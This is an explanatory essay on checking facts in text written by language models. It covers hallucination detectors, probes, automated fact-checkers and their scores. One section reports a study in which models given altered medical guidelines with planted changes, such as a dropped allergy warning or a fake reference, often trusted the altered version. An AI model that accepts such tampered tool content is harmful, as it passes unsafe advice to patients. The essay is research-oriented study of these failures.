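Lateral reading assesses a source as a whole, so it can miss a single false detail. If a respected museum's biography of Marie Curie wrongly gives 9 December as the date of her lecture, a reader may correctly conclude that the museum is reputable and then accept the date. Neither study tested this, since one concerned whole websites and the other whole articles. To catch an embedded fabrication, the reader has to check the claim itself, preferably without putting the suspect detail into the search. Searching for "Curie lecture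 9 December 1911" favours pages that share the mistake, while searching for the title of the lecture should lead to the printed text.

### Where expert judgement is needed

Records can't answer every question. A trial's files can confirm how many patients it enrolled and how the doctors assigned them to treatments, but judging whether that method was fair enough to support the conclusion takes someone who understands clinical trials. Even experts are far from reliable at this, and most of the reviewers in Baxt and colleagues' study missed an unsupported conclusion. Asking several people helps because they notice different flaws. It helps much less with a plausible false date, because there is little about it for any of them to notice.

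Expertise also helps in judging whether a source is suitable. One of the students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil asked a language model for a journal paper and received a PDF that university students had shared. The document existed, so it would have passed an existence check, and it might even have supported the claim. Someone who knows the field can see that it isn't the kind of source the claim needs. They can also recognize some false attributions immediately, such as the famous machine-learning methods credited to the wrong paper.

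An expert can decide which claims to look up first. *FLAWS* (2025), a test set of scientific papers with planted errors, proposes using software to mark possible errors so that human reviewers can concentrate on verifying those passages. This saves time on errors that look suspicious, but software that consults no outside source will miss many convincing fabrications. An expert can also check claims that look ordinary but matter a great deal, such as the dose behind a treatment recommendation or the one earlier result on which an argument depends.

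## Checks that a language model runs on itself

If a language model wrote a text, a reader can check a detail by asking the model for it again. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. Any one of them would look plausible in a biography, but someone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong.

Several kinds of software use evidence like this. They consult no outside record when checking a claim, so they are still plausibility checks, but they can use the model's other answers, its stated confidence or its internal activity.

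### Asking the model to review its answer

The simplest method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a longer version called chain-of-verification, in which the model fact-checks its answer before finalising it. Typically, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them and revises the draft where those answers contradict it.

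Another version, P(True), shows the model its own answer along with some alternatives, and uses the probability that the model's next word will be "True" as a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared P(True) with other methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. P(True) averaged 0.698, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1. The models were small and are now old, and P(True) seemed to work better on the larger ones, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

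Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't seem to help much. Kim and colleagues had models from several families answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. The models consistently gave high ratings to wrong answers. The ratings fell to nearly zero when a model declined to answer, but its response had already made the doubt clear.

A model's review also relies on the same training as its draft. If the model learned from a faulty web page that Marie Curie gave her lecture on 9 December, it will probably mark that date as correct when it reviews the draft.

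### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks whether a model's answers agree with each other instead of asking the model whether its answer is true. The model answers the same prompt several more times, and the method compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. Details that the model learned well should recur, while invented ones should vary. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works even on a chatbot whose internal workings are not public.

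Deciding what counts as agreement is difficult. A program that compares wording will sometimes treat matching claims as different and conflicting claims as the same. For example, "She spoke on 11 December" and "The lecture took place on December 11th" share few words but give the same date, while "She spoke on 11 December" and "She spoke on 9 December" differ only in the date.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

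1. The model answers the question several times (ten in most of their tests).
2. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula as

> semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

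where *p*ᵢ is the probability that an answer falls in group *i*, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the model's own probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for them.

Suppose a model answers five times when someone asks for the date of Curie's lecture:

| Answers | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "11 December 1911"; "It was on 11 December 1911"; "December 11th, 1911" | 11 December | 0.6 |
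| "9 December 1911" | 9 December | 0.2 |
| "She gave it on 10 December 1911" | 10 December | 0.2 |

With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers gave the same date and 1.61 if they gave five different dates. A program that treated each wording as a separate answer would get 1.61 here. It would also get 1.61 if all five sentences gave the right date in different words.

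The score measures how much the model's answers to the question vary, so it can't identify the right answer. In this example, it is 0.95 whether the biography gives the false date, 9 December, or the true one, 11 December, so a true date can be flagged too. If the model answers "9 December 1911" all five times, the score is 0 and the false date isn't flagged.

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. In one case, a model asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service correctly answered 1 October 1998, but some of its other answers gave only the year. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the correct answer.

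Li and colleagues tested several methods on four fairly small models, setting each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of sound questions. Semantic entropy caught 76% to 87% of the bad questions in TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 51% to 57% in CoQA (conversational questions). A method that compared wording caught only 30% to 57% in TriviaQA, though it often beat semantic entropy in CoQA. Combining four such scores gave steadier results and caught 82% to 91% in TriviaQA and 57% to 71% in CoQA.

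These figures probably overstate how well the methods work. Li and colleagues had each model answer every question 20 times and counted a question as bad if more than two answers were wrong. A question that the model got right 17 times out of 20 therefore counted as bad, which favors methods that look for disagreement among answers. Even if the figures are accurate, most of the claims that semantic entropy flagged in mostly accurate text would be true. If 2% of all claims were false, only about 9% to 15% of the flagged claims would be false.

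### Finding one false detail in a long answer

Most of these tests used short answers that each contained a single fact. A biography contains dozens of facts, and a model asked to write it again might discuss Curie's family where it had discussed her work. The two versions would then differ but not contradict each other.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore used software to split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim could answer. The original model answered each question three more times. The software calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over all the questions about that claim. They tested this on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other biography online. The method beat both P(True) and asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

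The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. A model asked "On what date did Curie give her lecture?" can give a different date from the one in the biography. The question "What did Curie do on 9 December 1911?" already includes the wrong date, and a model may answer without correcting it.

A newer approach flags names and dates while the model is still writing. As a model processes text, it represents each token (word fragment) internally as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small program that learns to read something from those numbers, in this case whether the token belongs to an invented detail. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

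> probability that the token is part of a hallucination = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of numbers for the token, **w** is a list of weights the probe has learned, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The highest score among the tokens of a name or date becomes the score for the whole detail, because the error may occupy only a small part of the detail. In "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the final "02".

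In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and references. They asked the models for as many specific details as possible, which encouraged invention. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then looked up the names, dates and citations and labelled each one as supported or not, and the probes learned to predict those labels.

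On long answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but training only on short answers was not enough for long ones. Many published scores come from trivia questions, so they may not hold for long answers.

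The probe looks nothing up, but it learned from labels based on web searches, including the wrong ones. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A person who independently checked 50 labels agreed with 84%. The system also labelled a detail as hallucinated when the search was inconclusive, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise details that are hard to find online. Its AUC of 0.90 measures agreement with these imperfect labels.

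*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, arguing that a linear probe misses more complicated patterns. It reports better detection of individual hallucinated tokens.

Probes need access to the model's internal activity, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text from other models, so a reader might be able to check a closed model's text by running it through an open model with a probe.

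### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing answers catches an invented detail only if the detail changes between attempts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception. Alansari and Luqman (2025) make a similar criticism of other internal methods in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Methods that measure uncertainty often fail when a model is confident in a wrong answer, and methods that measure consistency struggle with subtle factual errors.

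Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that changed when a model answered again from errors that it repeated. Larger models made far fewer of the first kind, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became more common. If this trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that sampling can't find. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on repeated errors.

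Running the same check again adds little. Suppose that half of a model's errors change between attempts and a check catches 90% of those, while the other half repeat and the check catches only 10%, the same rate at which it wrongly flags correct details. The first run catches 50% of the errors. Of the errors that remain, 90% are the repeating kind, so a second run would catch only 18% of them, even if it were independent of the first. Ten matching answers from one model about a date are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, because the model may be repeating the same error.

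A second model provides a more independent check than the model that wrote the text. The same study found that different models often repeat different errors, and that a probe caught these errors much better when it also used a second model's internal activity. But two models trained on similar web pages may have learned the same false date, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the printed lecture.

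### What happens when the question is reworded

Kim and colleagues studied persistent errors by testing whether rewording a question brings out the right answer. They took short factual questions from TriviaQA and a similar set called SimpleQA, and put them to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They combined these with several instructions and with five settings for how randomly the model chose its words. Wrong answers went into three classes:

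- a semantic illusion (named after the Moses illusion), if at least one version of the question produced the right answer
- expressed uncertainty, if no version produced the right answer but the model admitted doubt in at least one
- a confabulation, if every version produced a wrong answer without any admission of doubt

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between attempts, which is almost the opposite of what Kim and colleagues mean by it. From here on, the word has Kim and colleagues' meaning.

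Kim and colleagues sorted the questions twice. The first time, every instruction asked for a short answer and nothing else. The second time, they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, which saw only the original questions. Seven of the detectors relied on some measure of uncertainty, and these are their average results:

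| Class | Share of wrong answers, no invitation | Missed by detectors | Share of wrong answers, with invitation | Missed by detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Most of the apparent confabulations disappeared once the model was allowed to answer that it didn't know. The detectors missed half of the few that remained. In the first sorting, however, they missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions, so the claim that confabulations are the hardest to detect depends on the second sorting. The 50.4% average has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some detectors did far better than others.

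In both sortings, the detectors were best at flagging questions in the "expressed uncertainty" class. Kim and colleagues count this against the detectors, because an answer that expresses doubt is not a hallucination by their definition and already warns the reader. This criticism seems too harsh. A question belongs to that class if the model expressed doubt in any version, so the answer that the detectors scored could still have been confident. Flagging a confident answer is useful to a reader if the model would have withdrawn it under a different instruction.

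Methods that looked for doubt in the model's wording were the worst at catching confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that read the model's internal activity were the best at catching confabulations, and caught more of them than semantic illusions regardless of how many paraphrases the researchers used for sorting. This supports the case for probes, but not very strongly, because only four methods used internal activity and two of those also belonged to other groups.

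Detecting an error was also easier than correcting it. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

Users can't easily expose semantic illusions by rephrasing the question. For a typical illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. If paraphrases succeed independently at those rates, a user who tries five has a 39% chance of never getting the right answer from Gemma and a 50% chance with Llama. Even when the right answer appears, wrong answers will usually outnumber it.

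The classes also depend on how many versions of each question the researchers tried. A sixth or thirty-first version might bring out the right answer and change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the reported share of confabulations is an upper limit. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. The bigger limitation is that both models are small and the questions had short answers, so the results may not apply to a single false date in a long article by a much larger model.

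### Invented details in someone else's text

People also ask language models for help with text that somebody else wrote, such as a patient's notes. The model then has to detect errors in the text it was given, and its uncertainty about its own writing no longer matters.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 simulated medical cases that doctors had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models produced 5,400 outputs, and an output counted as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail. Without a warning, failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A cautionary prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%.

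Omar and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This made no significant difference. A temperature of zero makes a model's answers more consistent, but they can still consistently treat an invented disease as real.

These models are now old, and a test of newer ones had much better results. For *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about health, finance and law that began with a confident false assertion, introduced by a phrase such as "As we know". A response passed if a reader could tell from it that the assertion was wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 94.7% of the time on average after the researchers excluded meaningless responses, and OpenAI's GPT-5 also scored consistently high.

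Some of the improvement is probably real, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The false assertions in *AdversaRiskQA* came at the start of the question, concerned its main subject and reversed established facts that the model had learned. An invented laboratory test in a patient's notes is much closer to an embedded fabrication, because it contradicts no specific fact and appears among a dozen other plausible findings. The scoring also depended on another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5 had helped to write the benchmark questions.

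In a third experiment, the false detail was in a medical guideline. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 cases each. In each case, a model saw a genuine guideline excerpt and a version with a single change, such as a different dose, a missing allergy warning or a made-up reference. It had to choose the more trustworthy of the two without looking anything up.

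The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of the 10,500 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78.2% of the time, and the worst, Mixtral-8×7B, 44%. The order of the two versions affected the models' choices more than the alteration did, which had only a small effect. They picked whichever version came first 72.7% of the time, so they were right in 82.3% of comparisons when the genuine version came first and in only 36.7% when it came second.

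In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two guidelines as identical or equivalent, even though one might have lost a safety warning. In another 17.6%, the explanation explicitly mentioned their order. Some explanations treated an invented reference as additional evidence, although its DOI began with "10.9999/fake". Checking whether the reference existed would have immediately shown that it was invented.

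Stated confidence was again a poor guide, averaging 0.75 for right choices and 0.65 for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the 21 models. Presenting each pair in both orders would at least expose choices that depend on order alone, but the researchers didn't test any remedies.

A forced choice between two excerpts is artificial, and in one respect easier than ordinary reading, because the models had the true version beside the false one. A model that reads a single altered guideline can compare it only with what it learned in training.

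### Choosing which claims to look up

Internal checks need no outside record, so they can be applied to claims that no library or database covers. They can also require little computation. A linear probe adds almost none to the writing of the text, whereas Obeso and colleagues point out that checking a single sentence against outside sources may involve tens of claims, each with several searches. Sampling requires more computation than a probe but less than outside checking, because each extra answer takes about as much as the first.

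These checks are probably most useful for deciding what to look up first. In the earlier example of 100 claims with two fabrications, looking up 11 claims at random gives a 21% chance of finding at least one fabrication. If the reader instead looks up the claims that semantic entropy flags, also about 11, the chance is 76% at the lowest hit rate that Li and colleagues measured for it (51%) and 98% at the highest (87%). These figures assume, optimistically, that the method catches or misses each fabrication independently and works as well on a long text as on the short questions in their study. For errors that the model repeats every time, following the flags may be no better than picking claims at random.

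At those hit rates, a claim that the check doesn't flag still has a 0.3% to 1.1% chance of being false, compared with about 0.1% after a lookup. A drug dose or a quotation that an argument depends on is therefore worth looking up even if the model gives it the same way every time.

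## Software that checks each claim against sources

Looking up every claim in a text by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short biographies written by language models. An average biography contained between 26 and 41 atomic claims, depending on the model, and cost $4 to check. Software can replace the freelancers. A language model splits the text into claims and judges them against evidence from a search engine or database. Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia audit used this kind of software.

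### The Curie paragraph, step by step

The Curie paragraph contains about 16 atomic claims: two about her professions, two about her birth, three about Pierre and the 1903 prize, two about Pierre's death and her later work, three about the 1911 prize and four about the lecture. Only the date of the lecture is false.

If everything works, the software turns the end of the last sentence into a claim that makes sense alone, such as "Marie Curie gave her lecture for the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry on 9 December 1911". It searches for the lecture, retrieves the printed text, finds 11 December at the top and marks the claim as contradicted. But every step can go wrong in two ways:

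| Step | How the false date could get through | How the software could flag a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | It writes "Curie lectured in December 1911" and loses the day | It shortens "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes" to "the first person to win a Nobel Prize" |
| Make each claim readable by itself | "She gave it on 9 December" becomes "Curie was in Stockholm on 9 December", which may be true | "Pierre died in 1906" becomes "Curie died in 1906", which is false of Marie |
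| Choose which claims to check | It drops the date as a minor detail | It keeps "she continued their work", which is too vague for most sources to confirm |
| Write a search query | The query includes "9 December 1911" and finds a page with the same mistake | A query about Pierre's death says only "Curie death" and finds pages about Marie's |
| Retrieve passages | The passages describe the prize but give no date for the lecture | The passage about her birth ends just before it names Warsaw |
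| Judge the claim | The passage says "December 1911", and the judge accepts this as support for the 9th | The passage says she was born in the Russian Empire, and the judge thinks this rules out Warsaw |
| Combine the verdicts | It reports that sources support 15 of the 16 claims, and the reader trusts them all | It rejects the whole last sentence, including the correct title and place |

Language models are good at the first step, extracting claims from a text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. The software had missed only three claims and misstated one, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

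The format of the claims also matters. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows that software can lose important details when it reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object. A population figure for France that applies to 2026 and excludes the overseas departments becomes "France has population of 64.5 million", which a source that includes those departments would seem to contradict. The paper's program keeps the central statement and attaches each date, place or condition as a separate part. In the Curie example, it could accept the lecture, its title and its location while marking only the date as wrong.

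Choosing which claims to check is riskier. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, keeps a claim if it meets the usual requirements for an atomic claim, which the claim about 9 December does. But SAFE, a checker that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question the text answers. A date could easily seem irrelevant in an answer about why Curie won her second prize. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites earlier criticism that this step removes a significant number of checkable claims.

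A model's bias for or against a claim can also affect which evidence is found. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system that has a model write an imaginary fact-checking document about a claim, then uses that document to find real evidence. When they asked for documents that supported the claim, refuted it or stayed neutral, about half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each version, but the final verdicts changed little.

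Retrieval causes many of these checkers' errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their most accurate checker. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim, and in another 17%, irrelevant passages led the checker to the wrong verdict. Only one of the 30 mistakes came from misjudging the right passage.

SAFE searches Google and reads only the short extracts in the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE rejected the true claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the extracts didn't support it, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page do. Misleading extracts also led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

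Small error rates add up when a text contains many claims. If the software wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a rule that rejects any text with a flagged claim would reject 56% of paragraphs made up of 16 true claims.

### Two ways to score a text

Min and colleagues' score, called FActScore, is the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports:

> FActScore of a text = supported claims ÷ all claims

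A model's score is the average score of its texts, not counting the times it declines to answer. If the source supports everything in the Curie paragraph except the lecture date, the paragraph scores 15/16, or 94%.

The score doesn't penalise a text for saying very little. "Marie Curie was a chemist" scores 100%. The F1@K score, which researchers use with SAFE, corrects this by setting a target of *K* supported claims. It combines two numbers:

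> precision = supported claims ÷ all relevant claims
>
> recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A text with no supported claims scores zero. The following table compares three texts at two values of *K*:

| Text | Supported | Unsupported | FActScore | F1@K, *K* = 15 | F1@K, *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was a chemist" | 1 | 0 | 100% | 13% | 6% |
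| The Curie paragraph | 15 | 1 | 94% | 97% | 65% |
| A longer biography | 30 | 5 | 86% | 92% | 92% |

The paragraph scores higher with a target of 15, but the longer biography scores higher with a target of 30, although it contains five times as many unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues object that the choice of *K* is subjective, and this example shows that it can change which text scores higher. F1@K is a reasonable way to compare how informative and accurate two models are, but a text with a high score can still contain fabrications.

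### The first results

Min and colleagues had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check them against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those by Perplexity, which could search the web. These systems are several generations old, but their pattern of errors is still informative. ChatGPT's average fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography, when readers may be paying less attention.

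The researchers then built software to estimate the same scores. For each system, the best version of the software came within two percentage points of the human figure. But software can match the human score while misjudging individual claims, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the software misses 10 of them but wrongly flags 10 others. It will report the correct score of 80%, even though it found only half of the unsupported claims and half of its flags were wrong.

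Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well the software judged individual claims, using another F1 score that applies the same formula to the checker's precision of flags and hit rate. Their most accurate checker, ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia, scored 87.5% on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2% on ChatGPT's and 65.8% on Perplexity's. The checker would be expected to score lowest on Perplexity's biographies, because they had the fewest unsupported claims and precision depends on how common errors are. Yet its estimate of Perplexity's overall score, 72.3%, was almost exactly right.

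### How well newer checkers do

Later programs try to check fewer, better-chosen claims. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *ElementCheck*. Their own program, also called ElementCheck, checks simple sentences whole and complicated ones part by part. If the first search leaves a part unresolved, the program writes a new claim about that part and searches again.

The main test set, FastFact-Sent, contains 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers by language models, with labels based on human annotation. The other two sets contain answers about specialised scientific topics. Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

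| Checker | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy | Searches per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 94 | 58,900 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 34 | 30,800 |
| FastFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 5 | 22,800 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 21 | 25,400 |

The first two result columns are averages over all three test sets, and the costs are for FastFact-Sent alone. FastFact is cheap largely because it relies on the model's internal knowledge, and its figure in the search column counts only web page fetches.

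SAFE was the most expensive and barely beat guessing. The scoring may have disadvantaged it, because one rejected claim was enough to flag a sentence and SAFE splits text into far more claims than the others do. Still, its result is a good reason not to assume that more searches mean better checking.

ElementCheck did better with newer models as judges. Its best average was with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which gave a verdict on 93.6% of sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 70.4%. The comparison comes from ElementCheck's developers, and the program's advantage is partly that it judges more sentences. On sentences that both programs judged with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest.

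The second search helped much more than giving the judge more text. A simplified version with GPT-4o-mini caught only 16% of unsupported sentences when given ten search extracts. It caught 11% with twice as many extracts and 9% with text from full web pages, perhaps because irrelevant material made the judge less accurate. Searching again for the unresolved parts raised the share caught to 52%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 5% to 11%.

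With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the full program caught 80% of unsupported sentences in FastFact-Sent but also flagged 33% of supported ones. The earlier example of 100 claims assumed much better rates for a lookup, 95% and 5%. With the program's rates, the software would catch 1.6 of the two fabrications in that example on average and flag about 32 true claims, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. A claim that passed would have a 0.6% chance of being false, compared with 1.6% after the plausibility check and 0.1% after the lookup.

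This comparison is rough because the test used whole sentences and counted a sentence as unsupported if the evidence was merely insufficient. GPT-5.1 is also no longer among the strongest models. *NewsBench*, for example, uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 together as its judge and tests that judge on about 300 expert-labelled claims.

Checkers do better when someone supplies the evidence. Liu and colleagues used ClearFacts, a collection of claims that come with the passages needed to judge them. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 had F1 scores of 86% and 88% when they judged each claim whole. Splitting the claims first gave slightly lower scores, because wrongly rejecting one part meant rejecting the whole claim. Some of the remaining errors seem to be faults in the test. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but together with Min and colleagues' analysis, these results suggest that finding the right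 passage is harder than judging a claim against it.

### When the passage decides and when the judge does

If a language model judges the claims, what it learned in training may influence the verdict. Like a reader, it might accept 9 December because the date looks right, even if the search results don't confirm it.

Retrieved passages change verdicts. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's F1 score for checking its own biographies was 25.4% without them and 80.2% with them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) had small models judge answers to factual questions with and without retrieved passages. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, passages raised one judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. On TriviaQA, where the models already had more of the relevant information, the same judge improved by only 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model had written the answers.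 Passages help most on subjects the judge has little information about, and good fabrications are often about such subjects.

But a judge can also ignore a passage. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography described Samuel Oboh as Nigerian. A passage from Wikipedia called him "a Canadian architect", but the model still accepted the claim after retrieving passages from the same page. The researchers attribute this to a strong association between his name and a nationality. A method that scored the claim's words by how well they matched the retrieved text, without asking a model to judge the claim, correctly rejected it.

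*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) recorded how models assessed claims before they were shown evidence. The models generally filled gaps in their knowledge or updated old facts more readily than they corrected confident errors, and some errors persisted even when the evidence was accurate.

A judge's beliefs can also lead it to reject true claims. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two small models as judges to decide which claims from a stream of truths and lies another model should learn. Both were strict and tended to reject claims that conflicted with their existing beliefs. With a judge alone, 21 to 23 of every 1,000 learned claims were lies. A fuller system, which let claims with a supporting source bypass the judge, reduced this to between 5 and 9. The judge had approved all the remaining lies.

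To save money, some programs let a model judge some claims without searching for sources. *EAVer* (2026) sends a claim to the search engine only when its model isn't confident enough to judge the claim directly. This is sensible for "Warsaw is in Poland", but the model could also accept a convincing false date without a search.

Other programs try to exclude the model's own beliefs through instructions. The judge in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) must use only the supplied evidence, pay close attention to numbers and answer "Not Enough Evidence" when the passages don't settle the matter. *OpenFC* (2026) requires its model to search before giving a verdict and to look for evidence on both sides. A model may not follow such instructions perfectly.

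So the objection is partly right. If the passage states the fact directly and the judge doesn't already strongly favor an answer, it only has to compare two statements. The Curie date should be a case like this, because few models will strongly favor a particular day for her lecture. But if the passages don't give the date, or the judge strongly favors a common misconception, the verdict can still depend on how plausible the claim seems.

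A user can test whether the judge relies on the passage by showing it the printed lecture with its real date, then a copy with the date changed to 9 December. A judge that relies on the passage will reject the biography's date the first time and accept it the second. If the verdict stays the same, it doesn't depend on the passage. Asking the judge to quote the words that support its verdict also helps, since a person can quickly see whether the quotation gives a date.

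### What a high score can hide

FActScore gives every claim equal weight. If an article about a medicine makes 50 claims and the only false one is a dose ten times too high, the article scores 98%. Adding 50 true claims about the manufacturer's history raises the score to 99%, but the article is just as dangerous.

Omissions don't lower the score either. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its precision is high even though it leaves out the most important part of the story.

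Estimates for a single text are also too rough to show whether it contains one fabrication. Liu and colleagues compared their program's scores for 157 biographies with scores based on human annotation. The two sets of scores ranked the biographies similarly but differed by about eight percentage points on average. One false claim in 50 changes the score by only two points. Anyone relying on a text therefore needs the list of flagged claims as well as the score, and should look up the most important claims even if the software has accepted them.

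### "Not found" is not "false"

Many scores group claims that a source contradicts with claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found that three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia didn't mention.

They also examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. For 13 of them, a single sentence on Wikipedia was enough to contradict the claim. For seven others, the evidence was that a page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. One such claim said that Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. That counts against the claim only if those pages are complete. Another three of the 30 were annotator errors.

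Distinguishing contradicted sentences from unresolved ones is harder for software. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, on the sentences that all three programs had judged, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 74% when it only had to separate supported sentences from the rest. This fell to 57% when it also had to separate contradicted sentences from unresolved ones. Guessing among the three categories would score 33%.

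If a checker's only source doesn't give the date of Curie's lecture, it should return "not found" for both 11 December and 9 December. A score that counts both as errors would penalise a biographer who took the correct date from the printed lecture. *OpenFC* has one outcome for claims that the evidence can't resolve and another for conflicting evidence. A reader can then start with the contradicted claims and look for a better source for the unresolved ones.

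### False stories made from true claims

A text can mislead even if every atomic claim in it is true. Consider this version of Curie's life:

> Pierre Curie died. Marie Curie continued their work. She and Pierre then shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.

Pierre died, Marie continued their work, and the couple shared the prize with Becquerel. But they won the prize in 1903, three years before Pierre died. Software that checks these events separately will find support for each.

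*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of stories that present events from a source in a misleading order. The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth new story in which the events seemed to happen in the new order. In one summary, a woman called Amy has a violent partner, Mike, and later they break up and she goes out with another man. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

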